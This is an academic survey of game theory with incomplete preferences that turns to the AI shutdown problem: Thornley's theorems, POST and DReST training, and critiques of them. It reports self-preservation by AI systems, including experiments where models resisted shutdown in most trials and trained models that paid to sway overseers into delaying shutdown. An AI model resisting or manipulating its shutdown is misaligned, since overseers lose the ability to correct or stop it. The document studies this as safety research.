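Aumann's 1962 utility theory without completeness replaces an incomplete preference with one utility function that respects all the player's strict preferences and indifferences. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains that maximising such a function always leads to an option to which the player prefers no other. But a single function can't show which pairs were incomparable, and maximising it can miss other options that the player might equally well choose. In a game, using one function per player therefore finds some of the equilibria but may miss others.

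Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proved that using every completion finds them all. Write E(G) for the set of equilibria of a game G with incomplete preferences. Then

E(G) = the union of E(G′) over all completions G′ of G,

where a completion of the game has one completion for each player and keeps strict preferences strict.

Any equilibrium of a completion G′ is also an equilibrium of G, because a player who strictly preferred a deviation in G would still strictly prefer it in every completion. Conversely, at an equilibrium of G, no player strictly prefers any of its deviations, so each player can rank the equilibrium outcome above every outcome that was incomparable to it. This creates no cycle, and the player can then settle its remaining comparisons in any consistent way. The strategies are an equilibrium of the resulting game.

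Most completions are not weighted sums, however. Bade's simpler procedure, which varies only the weights, works only if the payoffs are concave, which roughly means that when a player averages two of its strategies, each component of its payoff is at least the average of the two strategies' payoffs in that component. Mixed strategies in a finite game meet this condition because the expected payoff of a mixture is exactly the average.

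Nash's existence theorem therefore still holds in these games. An analyst can choose any positive weights, apply the theorem to the weighted game, and obtain an equilibrium of the original game. The weights must be positive because a player with zero weight on safety would be content with (1, 0) even if (1, 1) were available.

### Too many equilibria

In the warehouse game, if the robots can randomise, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Shifting probability from driving safely to driving fast always raises a robot's expected speed and lowers its expected safety, so no mixture is strictly better than any other.

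Bade acknowledges that incomplete preferences make strictly preferred deviations harder to find, so more strategies qualify as equilibria. The standard ways of discarding implausible equilibria, such as requiring them to survive small mistakes by the players, help less than one might hope. Trying every completion isn't practical either, since even two components allow infinitely many weights. Hamel and Löhne quote an earlier researcher, Corley, who called solving all the weighted games an "impossible task".

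A large set of equilibria can still be a correct result. If a designer has given no guidance about trading speed against safety, nobody can use a theory of rational choice to predict which the robots will favour. But partial guidance may be enough. If the designer can say only that speed deserves less than a third of the weight, both robots will drive safely, without anyone agreeing on an exact exchange rate.

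### Strategies that neither combine nor protect

Hamel and Löhne point out that two useful properties of ordinary zero-sum games fail when payoffs are vectors. Strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium together, although Aumann believed they would, and an equilibrium strategy no longer comes with a worst-case guarantee.

Suppose an attacker steals money and records from a company. The table shows the attacker's gain in each, which is also the defender's loss.

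| | Defence L | Defence R |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Attack B** | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

A against L is an equilibrium, because switching to B would get the attacker more records but less money, and switching to R would lose the defender less money but more records. B against R is also an equilibrium. But if the attacker plays A from the first equilibrium and the defender plays R from the second, the result is not an equilibrium, because the attacker gets (1, 1) and would get more records and more money by switching to B.

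Attack A also gives poor protection to the player who chooses it, even though it is part of an equilibrium. The defender can limit that player to (1, 1), whereas B yields at worst (1, 3), (2, 2) or something between them, all of which are better. Playing an equilibrium strategy in such a game therefore gives an AI system no assurance about its worst case.

Hamel and Löhne's alternative compares strategies by the whole set of losses that an opponent could impose. One strategy is at least as good as another if, for every loss possible under the first, the second allows some loss that is at least as large on every component. A strategy is minimal if no other strategy is strictly better by this test. In one of their examples, a player chooses a row and suffers these losses:

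| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| **Row 2** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Row 1 is better than row 2 in one column and worse in the other, so comparing them column by column doesn't show which row is better. Comparing their sets of possible losses favors row 2, because every loss possible under row 2 is smaller than (4, 4). The minimal mixed strategies are those that choose row 1 at most a third of the time.

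An older approach instead assumes the worst loss on every component at once. It treats row 2 as risking a loss of (3, 3), although no choice by the opponent produces it. Hamel and Löhne argue that this makes players far too cautious.

Each player can find its minimal strategies without knowing what the other has picked, so any combination of minimal strategies is acceptable, but such a combination need not be an equilibrium. Hamel and Löhne therefore define new equilibria that meet both requirements and prove that they exist. Their method may still leave a wide choice. For example, the same test would not narrow the options in the warehouse game, where a fast robot risks (2, 0), a safe one risks (0, 1), and neither is better.

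### Equilibria that disappear when players randomise

Allowing players to randomise can eliminate equilibria when payoffs are vectors. Suppose a robot chooses among three routes worth (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0.9, 0.9), regardless of what the other players do. If it must pick a single route, the balanced one is an equilibrium choice, because each of the others is worse on one component. But tossing a fair coin between the other two gives an expected payoff of (1, 1), which is better on both components. This can't happen when each payoff is a single number, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

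No choice of weights makes the balanced route the best option, because it is worth 0.9 under any weights, while the better of the other two is always worth at least 1. Evren shows more generally that, under some conditions on the preferences, a pure equilibrium can be found using weights exactly when no player has a mixed strategy it would strictly prefer.

Whether the robot should give up the balanced route depends on what the payoffs measure. The coin produces a fast, unsafe trip half the time and a slow, safe one the other half, so no single trip yields (1, 1). If the robot makes thousands of trips and only the totals matter, the coin is better. If every trip has to be reasonably safe, expected safety is the wrong measure, and discarding the balanced route would be a mistake.

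### Scores relative to a reference point

Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, recover these lost equilibria by replacing weighted sums with other value functions. Their method needs no concavity or mixing. For two components, a simple version scores a payoff (y₁, y₂) against a reference point (r₁, r₂):

score = min(y₁ − r₁, y₂ − r₂).

A player with this score judges each option by whichever component does worst relative to the reference. If the balanced route is the reference, it scores 0 and the other two routes score −0.9, so the balanced route becomes the best choice.

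In the paper's main application, two firms care about both profit and revenue. Given that the first firm chooses medium output, the second has these options:

| Second firm's output | Profit | Revenue | Score relative to medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 6.0 | −0.40 |
| Medium | 2.76 | 6.4 | 0 |
| High | 2.04 | 7.5 | −0.72 |

Medium output is an equilibrium choice, but it isn't the best choice under any weights. It does at least as well as low output only if the weight on profit is at most about 0.22, and at least as well as high output only if that weight is at least about 0.60. This equilibrium is easy to find using the score.

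More generally, a value function must meet two conditions. It must give a higher value to any deviation that the player strictly prefers, and it must give a deviation a higher value than the reference point only if the player strictly prefers that deviation. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues prove that, if such functions exist, every equilibrium with incomplete preferences is an equilibrium of an ordinary game that uses them. They also show that neither condition can be dropped.

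The main drawback is that the reference point is the equilibrium the analyst wants to find, so the analyst has to try every combination of strategies as the reference point. One value function that meets the conditions at the reference point assigns a deviation +1 if the player strictly prefers it, 0 if it is equally good, and −1 otherwise. This function only restates the definition of equilibrium.

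The minimum formula can also accept strategies that are not an equilibrium, because a deviation that improves one component and leaves the other unchanged scores 0, the same as not deviating. For some preferences, no value function can preserve every strict preference. An example is a player that always puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, when both vary continuously. Even when the method works perfectly, it adds equilibria to a set that was already too large.

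### Drones with incomplete preferences

The games discussed so far have a single round. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) studies games in which two players take turns moving between states. Their preferences concern goals over time, such as "eventually deliver package 1". One play of the game can meet several goals, so players need to compare combinations of goals.

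To do this, Kulkarni and colleagues build a preference automaton, a small machine that reads the events of a play one by one and tracks which goals the players have met. It comes with a graph showing which of the machine's states a player prefers. Combining the automaton with the original game gives a larger game in which players can compare two plays by comparing the states where they end.

In the paper's example, two drones, A and B, carry three packages across a grid of 25 cells within 10 time steps. They can swap packages when they are in neighbouring cells and damage each other when they are in the same cell. A's starting cell is fixed, and the designer has to choose B's.

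Suppose first that the drones have the same preferences, and both would rather deliver package 1 and at least one other package than deliver only one. B should then start in one of four cells from which they can do this in time. From one of these cells, B fetches package 3 while A fetches package 1, then they meet and swap packages, and each delivers the one it received. This takes 9 steps.

Kulkarni and colleagues state that when the drones share preferences, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if the drones prefer no other reachable outcome to the one it produces. Every such pair is an equilibrium, so at least one always exists, but there can also be worse equilibria. Suppose B can deliver nothing without A's help, and B's strategy is to keep any package it receives. A then does best to deliver one package alone. B never receives a package, so it gains nothing by changing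 its strategy. The off-switch game had a bad equilibrium of the same kind.

Their printed definition of equilibrium also contains a slip. It forbids any deviation that is at least as good as the player's current strategy, which would rule out every equilibrium because the current strategy is at least as good as itself. The surrounding text and the later version of the work make clear that the definition should forbid only deviations the player strictly prefers.

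### Drones with opposed preferences

Now suppose B wants the opposite of what A wants. A prefers delivering package 1 to delivering only package 2 or only package 3. It also prefers delivering both 2 and 3 to delivering just one of them, but it doesn't rank delivering both against delivering package 1.

Kulkarni and colleagues give each outcome a rank. An outcome has rank 0 if the player prefers no other outcome to it. The outcomes that pass the same test once those of rank 0 are removed have rank 1, and so on. A maximal sure winning strategy guarantees the player the lowest possible rank, whatever the opponent does. The algorithm finds one by checking whether the player can force an outcome of rank 0, then of rank 1 or lower, and continuing until the answer is yes. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the game multiplied by the highest rank.

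B can stop A from delivering anything if it starts in any of three cells. From one of them, it can reach every package before A does. When B can't keep A from the packages, A can guarantee an outcome of rank 0. Delivering package 1 and delivering the other two both have rank 0, so this guarantee doesn't determine which A will do.

Ranks also impose an order on some outcomes that the player cannot compare. This can invalidate the paper's proof that any two maximal sure winning strategies form an equilibrium. The proof assumes that, when preferences are opposed, every outcome's ranks for the two players add up to the same number, which may not hold when some outcomes are incomparable.

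Suppose A prefers gold to silver, silver to bronze, and red to blue, but can't compare a medal with a colour. B's preferences are the reverse.

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank for A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Rank for B** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A can take silver or let B choose between red and blue. Neither player can guarantee better than rank 1, since B might choose blue and A might take silver. Letting B choose is therefore a maximal sure winning strategy for A, and choosing red is one for B. But this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium, because B would gain by switching to blue.

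Comparing outcomes by rank can also miss equilibria. If A only has to choose between bronze and red, choosing bronze is an equilibrium because A can't compare the two, but comparing by rank rules it out because bronze has the worse rank.

An equilibrium still exists in the opposed case, which can be shown by completing the players' preferences. Suppose A minimises its own rank for the outcome, and B maximises A's rank instead of minimising its own. These rules complete their opposed preferences and make the game an ordinary zero-sum one. If the game has a time limit, as the drones' game does, the players' cautious strategies form an equilibrium of the completed game, and therefore of the original. In the example, B would then choose blue.

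### Drones with partly aligned preferences

When the drones' preferences partly agree, the result depends on which drone needs help. A drone needs help if the best rank it can guarantee alone is worse than the best it could reach with the other's help.

Suppose A most wants package 1 to arrive before the others and, failing that, wants package 2 to arrive first and then package 1. B reverses these two wishes. From one starting cell, B cannot deliver any package in time on its own, while A can deliver package 1 without help. If A ignores B's preferences, B ends up at rank 2. If A is willing to help when doing so doesn't worsen its own outcome, B passes it package 2, and A delivers package 1 followed by package 2. A still gets its best outcome, and B improves to rank 1.

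Both results are equilibria, and A's payoff doesn't favour either. Kulkarni and colleagues call the difference A's attitude, which works as a rule for selecting an equilibrium. Designers of AI systems that serve different people may want to specify this attitude explicitly, because each system's goals alone would not produce it.

From another cell, each drone can guarantee only rank 2 alone, but together they can deliver package 2 and then package 1, which has rank 1 for A and rank 0 for B. When both drones need each other like this, Kulkarni and colleagues equate the equilibria with efficient outcomes, in which neither drone can do better without the other doing worse. But an efficient outcome is not always an equilibrium. Suppose A hands over a package, and B can then make either a delivery that suits both or one that suits only B. The shared delivery may be efficient and better for both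 than working alone, but B would still gain by deviating.

### Drones that do not always go where they intend

*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) extends the opposed case to games with chance. Each drone now reaches its intended cell with probability 0.8 and lands in an adjacent one with probability 0.2. The drones also move at the same time instead of taking turns.

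A strategy now has to secure the best possible rank with probability 1. The algorithm works through the ranks as before, but each check can take time proportional to the square of the game's size. Given B's starting cell, the designer can use the algorithm to find the cells from which A can guarantee an outcome of rank 0.

The definition of equilibrium assumes very cautious players, who compare strategies by their worst possible outcomes. A strategy that loses a package one time in a thousand therefore counts the same as one that loses it half the time. This makes sense if any loss is unacceptable, but it ignores most of the information a designer could get from the probabilities. The proof that the resulting strategies form an equilibrium again assumes that the two players' ranks have a constant sum, so the same caveat applies.

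### When an equilibrium exists, and how hard it is to find

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude from their 2024 analysis that every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium. Some of their proofs have gaps, but earlier work supports the conclusion for games that must end. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, proved that three statements about sequential games are equivalent:

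- The players' preferences contain no cycles.
- Every sequential game with these preferences has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every sequential game with these preferences has a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning strategies that form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach.

A computer checked the whole proof. The proof's central step sorts the outcomes into an order that respects the preferences, which is again a completion. Incomplete preferences therefore don't prevent these games from having an equilibrium, but cyclic preferences can. If a single player chooses between a and b and prefers each to the other, that player will always want to switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

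For games that can go on forever, Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if each player's preferences are reflexive and transitive and sort the possible plays into finitely many classes that meet a technical condition. Their proof also works by completing the preferences. With infinitely many classes, even a player acting alone may have no best choice, for instance if it wants to reach a target as late as possible.

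Subgame perfect equilibria can fail to exist in endless games even when players rank everything. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*, give an example in which two players take turns and either can stop the game:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player** | The second stops | It stops | Nobody ever stops |
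| **Second player** | Nobody ever stops | It stops | The first stops |

If the second player never stops, the first will stop. But if the second expects the first to stop soon, it will stop before the first does, and then the first would rather wait. So no set of strategies is an equilibrium from every point of the game. The same paper shows that it can take exponential time to decide whether a game has a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives each player at least a specified payoff.

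Designers want to choose a strategy for one system so that the outcome meets a specification once the other agents settle into an equilibrium around it. This is a harder problem than determining whether an equilibrium exists. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, analyse it for preferences that an automaton can compute by reading two plays side by side. These preferences may be incomplete or even cyclic.

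If the specification has to hold in at least one equilibrium, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable strategy exists, using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If it has to hold in every equilibrium, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for all such games. An algorithm can still check whether a given finite-memory strategy meets the specification in every equilibrium. Designers who can't count on the other agents to choose a favourable equilibrium can therefore test a proposed system, but for preferences this general, no procedure can always tell them whether a safe design exists.

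## Agents given incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown

In the off-switch game, a robot accepts shutdown because it is uncertain what its goal should be, so a robot that is sure of the wrong goal lacks that reason to accept it. Some researchers therefore look for preferences that would make an agent accept shutdown whatever its goal is. One proposal is to deliberately leave some outcomes unranked.

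### Why useful agents interfere with the button

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that meets three requirements:

- It shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
- It does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard. In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else. If the agent prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the opposite outcome, it will reliably try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

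- The agent's ranking of two options does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It does not care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between outcomes it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

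The last condition does most of the work, because preventing a press simply shifts probability toward the outcome the agent prefers.

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare if preferences are complete. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, where a trajectory is the whole course of events until the agent shuts down. Between trajectories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it finds a short trajectory with 3 facts as good as a long one with 2, it must prefer a short one with 4 facts to that long one. Each long trajectory can therefore tie with at most one short trajectory. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory, at most 6 are ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

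Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time, energy or computing power. The third theorem shows that patient agents with complete preferences will often use these resources to interfere anyway. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown before that step. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to interfere.

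Designers could instead train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button, which would violate the third condition of the first theorem. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of manipulation that came up in training, and a large enough gain might outweigh its dislike.

### No preference between trajectories of different lengths

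Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. The fact-finding agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 when both trajectories are short or both are long, but would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. Short and long trajectories have to be incomparable rather than equally good, because if two were equally good, adding a fact to one would make the agent prefer it.

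Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality, which applies when the length is uncertain. Roughly, a neutral agent never pays a cost to shift probability between trajectory lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it will shut down. Suppose that blocking the button costs the agent one fact whether or not the block works:

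| | Chance of early shutdown | Facts if it shuts down early | Facts if it doesn't | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the button alone** | 50% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| **Block the button** | 10% | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts blocks the button. A neutral agent compares 4 facts with 3 and 10 with 9, and leaves the button alone because blocking yields one fact fewer in each case. If blocking did not reduce the number of facts, Neutrality would not rule it out, so the proposal depends on resistance leaving the agent with less of what it values.

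### Training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents with a reward function called DReST. An agent plays the same environment many times without being able to tell the rounds apart, and chooses a trajectory length each time. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long trajectory ten times in a row has its next reward multiplied by 0.59 if it chooses long again, and by 1.69 if it chooses short. It does best by mixing the lengths evenly and collecting as much as possible at each.

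Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied this to neural networks that collect coins on a grid, where a button delays shutdown. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They measured neutrality as entropy in bits, which is 1 when the agent splits evenly between two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one. The table shows results on new grids, averaged over five training runs for each of two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C.

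| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| **A2C** | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that usefulness rose, and suggest that randomising helped prevent overfitting. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, and gave it 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. It did so 47% of the time, compared with 91% for a model trained with an ordinary reward. But a model that had only learned to choose at random between the two options would also do so about half the time.

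An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, addresses this with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. They then tested them on 500 prompts of an unfamiliar kind, which let the models pay to make a longer trajectory more likely. As in the example above, paying raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length.

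| | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.62 and 0.30 | 59% and 0.6% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.42 and 0.23 | 53% and 0% |

The models learned something more specific than extra randomness, which would have moved these probabilities toward one half. They are still far from neutral, since a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown. A model that does so with probability 0.30 has about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent opportunities. In a control where influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, a neutral agent should choose to influence it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama became reluctant, so it may have learned a broader aversion to influencing shutdown.

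These were multiple-choice questions, and agents that act over many steps may behave differently. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to test this by turning any agent trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

### Contracts that complete an agent's preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences will not last. They model an agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

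| | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their committee cannot rank anchovy against either topping. It refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy because John objects, and it refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni because David objects. It can therefore get stuck with mushroom, even though those two swaps would have led to pepperoni.

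John and David can solve this with a contract. John agrees to stop vetoing the first swap and David the second, each with a probability chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, by making a commitment or modifying itself. An agent designed to accept shutdown might then acquire preferences about whether its shutdown button is pressed.

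Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument depends on the committee's rule of considering one swap at a time. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends at least as well by every standard and better by at least one. The agent then chooses freely among the rest.

Two sequences of swaps show the difference. In the first, the committee starts with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and only then swap anchovy for pepperoni. In the second, it starts with pepperoni and can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for mushroom. In each sequence, the committee knows both offers in advance.

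| Rule | Possible results, starting with mushroom | Possible results, starting with pepperoni |
|---|---|---|
| **Swap only if both gain** | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| **Choose freely whenever two options are incomparable** | Any of the three | Any of the three |
| **Caprice Rule** | Anchovy or pepperoni | Anchovy or pepperoni |

Under the Caprice Rule, the committee never ends with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni, so there is no loss for a contract to repair. The committee still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Thornley's reply therefore works here, provided the agent looks ahead.

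Thornley argues that an agent that doesn't look ahead won't notice what it missed and so has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their committee is oddly short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing contracts. They suggest that this could describe an agent whose designer or training process plans ahead on its behalf. Thornley accepts that training might complete an agent's preferences in this way, but says designers who want the agent to accept shutdown should try to prevent it.

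The Caprice Rule also makes an agent's choices depend on its past choices. An agent that gave up pepperoni for anchovy must refuse mushroom, although another agent holding anchovy could accept it. One commenter objected that such an agent's preferences become complete as it makes more choices. Thornley answered that this might take a very long time or never happen. But he conceded that an agent that finds two outcomes incomparable has no reason to stop itself from acquiring a preference between them, since neither choice is worse by its current standards.

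Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes another rule for avoiding sure losses. A commenter on the post objects that an agent following this rule would choose a plan as soon as someone switched it on, and then act as if its preferences were complete. That would defeat the purpose of giving it incomplete preferences if the plan depended on nobody pressing the shutdown button.

### Is the problem serious enough to justify the cost?

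In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks an agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request could likewise persuade an AI agent that continuing would be disastrous. The agent might also care about respecting the request, in which case it would no longer be indifferent to manipulating the button. Showing that shutdown is difficult when a catastrophe is at stake would require showing that agents are likely to disregard even emphatic requests.

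Thornley intends POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned bad goals, and those may be the very agents that disregard requests. The disagreement is therefore about how likely such agents are, and the evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen language models that asking for their next maths problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. With an instruction to allow shutdown in the prompt, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The experiment is weak evidence about catastrophes, because nothing harmful would have happened if the models had continued, and the models date from 2025.

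Thorstad's second objection is that POST imposes a high "safety tax". When an agent can choose its trajectory length, POST training makes it choose randomly between lengths, however much more it could achieve by running longer. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two lengths can lose up to half of what the best policy would achieve, and one that splits them evenly among ten can lose up to nine tenths.

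Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of usefulness in the experiments does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same time. Thornley argues that neutral agents would still be useful in practice, since they work as well as an agent that has no control over its shutdown. The researchers have not yet tested this. A neutral agent would also give up nothing to avoid an accidental shutdown that nobody wants.

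### Giving shutdown priority over every task

Benavoli and colleagues keep the robot's preferences about shutdown complete and give up a different axiom. They first assume that the robot's utility is the value of its task plus the value of shutting down. Such a robot cannot be both useful and willing to shut down unless the value of shutting down depends on what the person has asked for. Even then, a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite value placed on obedience.

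They therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority. The robot compares options first by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, so no single real-valued utility function can represent these preferences. Suppose the best outcome is to obey and do the task well, the next best is to obey and do it badly, and the worst is to disobey. No gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle outcome, because any chance of disobeying makes the gamble worse.

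Lexical priority ensures that no prize is large enough to justify disobedience. But if the first level covers only instructions that the robot has received, the robot still prefers not to receive one, because without it the robot can finish its task. By Thornley's first theorem, it would try to prevent the instruction. Designers would have to add a rule against such interference to the first level too, and the robot might again learn to recognise only some forms of it.

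Small risks are another difficulty. A robot would have to accept any loss in its task to reduce its chance of missing an instruction by even one in a billion, so it might spend all its time checking its receiver.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest that the system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions, could have lexical priority over users' requests. But they note that in 2025 Schlatter and colleagues found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

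### How lexical priority can remove every equilibrium

Nash's existence theorem requires real-valued payoffs, so it does not cover players with lexical preferences. Suppose the first player in the coin-matching game wins if the coins match, and prefers showing heads only as a tie-breaker. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player's expected payoff before the tie-breaker is 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails.

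- If q is above 1/2, the first player always shows heads. The second player's best response is always to show tails, so q would have to be 0.
- If q is below 1/2, the first player always shows tails. The second player's best response is always to show heads, so q would have to be 1.
- If q is exactly 1/2, heads and tails are equally good for winning, so the tie-breaker makes the first player always show heads. Then q would again have to be 0.

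No value of q works, so the game has no equilibrium, even though both players can randomise.

A robot could face the same problem if it can listen for shutdown instructions on only one of two channels and an attacker can jam one of them. Hearing the instruction has lexical priority over the robot's task, but the first channel is slightly better for the task. If the attacker jams each channel half the time, the robot always listens to the first. The attacker then does better by always jamming the first, and the robot switches to the second.

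An equilibrium exists again if the secondary preference has a finite weight. Suppose the first coin player receives a small bonus ε for showing heads. In equilibrium, that player mixes evenly and the second shows heads with probability 1/2 − ε/4. As ε shrinks, both players approach an even mixture, but the even mixture is not an equilibrium when the preference is lexical. A designer could therefore give obedience a very large finite weight instead of lexical priority, but a large enough prize would then outweigh it.

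Incomplete preferences do not cause this problem. If the first player could not rank winning against showing heads, the game would still have an equilibrium, like other finite games with vector payoffs. The lexical ranking is one completion of those incomplete preferences, and under it the game has no equilibrium. Lexical preferences also do not remove an equilibrium in which each player's best response is unique, because there are no ties to break. The meeting game has two such equilibria, in which both assistants pick the same day.

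### Neutral agents among other agents

Thornley's theorems concern a single agent, and the DReST experiments do not put trained agents in games with other strategic agents. A reply published with the June 2026 results concedes that POST does not stop an agent from creating other agents if doing so helps it at every trajectory length. Exact copies would also be neutral, and the original would not give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people might notice in time.

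A rival gains no leverage over a neutral agent by threatening to shut it down, because the agent would give up nothing to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, the agent would use no resources to protect its shutdown button from a rival.

Bribes are a greater concern. Suppose another agent tries to keep the fact-finding agent running by offering it two extra facts at every trajectory length if it blocks its shutdown button. Blocking the button loses the agent one fact, so the neutral agent gains one fact overall whether or not it shuts down early, and it accepts the bribe. The control in the June experiments had this structure, and Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in it, as a neutral agent should.

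## Games in which computation has a cost

In most of the games so far, the computation a player's strategy uses does not affect the player's payoff. In practice, it may reduce the payoff by using time, memory or money, and this changes which strategies are best responses. Separately, it may be impossible to find an equilibrium in a reasonable time, even in a game where computation does not affect payoffs.

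### Players that choose programs

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, address the first problem by having each player choose a program that reads the player's type, may toss coins, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each program and input. The number can represent running time, memory, program length, or the difficulty of replacing a familiar program with a new one. Each player's payoff depends on all players' actions and complexities. Nash equilibrium in such a machine game is defined as usual, with programs in place of strategies.

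The complexity of other players' computations matters in races, for example, because a player has to be faster than the others. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, mention the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant can think for longer before pressing the buzzer or answer quickly and risk a mistake.

### Guessing whether a number is prime

Suppose a player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. If computation is free, the only equilibrium of this one-player game is to work out the answer, however long the number is. If working it out costs c dollars, the player nets 2 − c dollars, which is more than passing earns only if c is below 1.

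The player could also answer without computing anything. About 2.9% of odd numbers with 100 binary digits are prime, so a program that always answers "composite" is usually right, but it incurs a large penalty when it is wrong.

| Program | Expected payoff with 100 binary digits |
|---|---|
| **Work out the answer** | 2 − c |
| **Always pass** | 1 |
| **Always answer "composite"** | About −27 |

Halpern and Pass expect most people to pass once the numbers get long. This is right only up to a point, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so always answering "composite" beats passing.

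In an ordinary Bayesian game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type the player might have. This is no longer true when computation has a cost. Suppose a player can either say whether a number is prime or pass, and passing is best on average. If the number happens to be prime, the best program for that number outputs "prime" without checking, which earns 2 with no computation cost. But the player can't know that this is the program to use without costly computation.

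### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The only equilibrium of the ordinary game is for both players to choose each action at random a third of the time. Halpern and Pass give every deterministic program a complexity of 1 and every randomising program a complexity of 2. When they subtract the complexity of each player's program from that player's payoff, the game no longer has an equilibrium.

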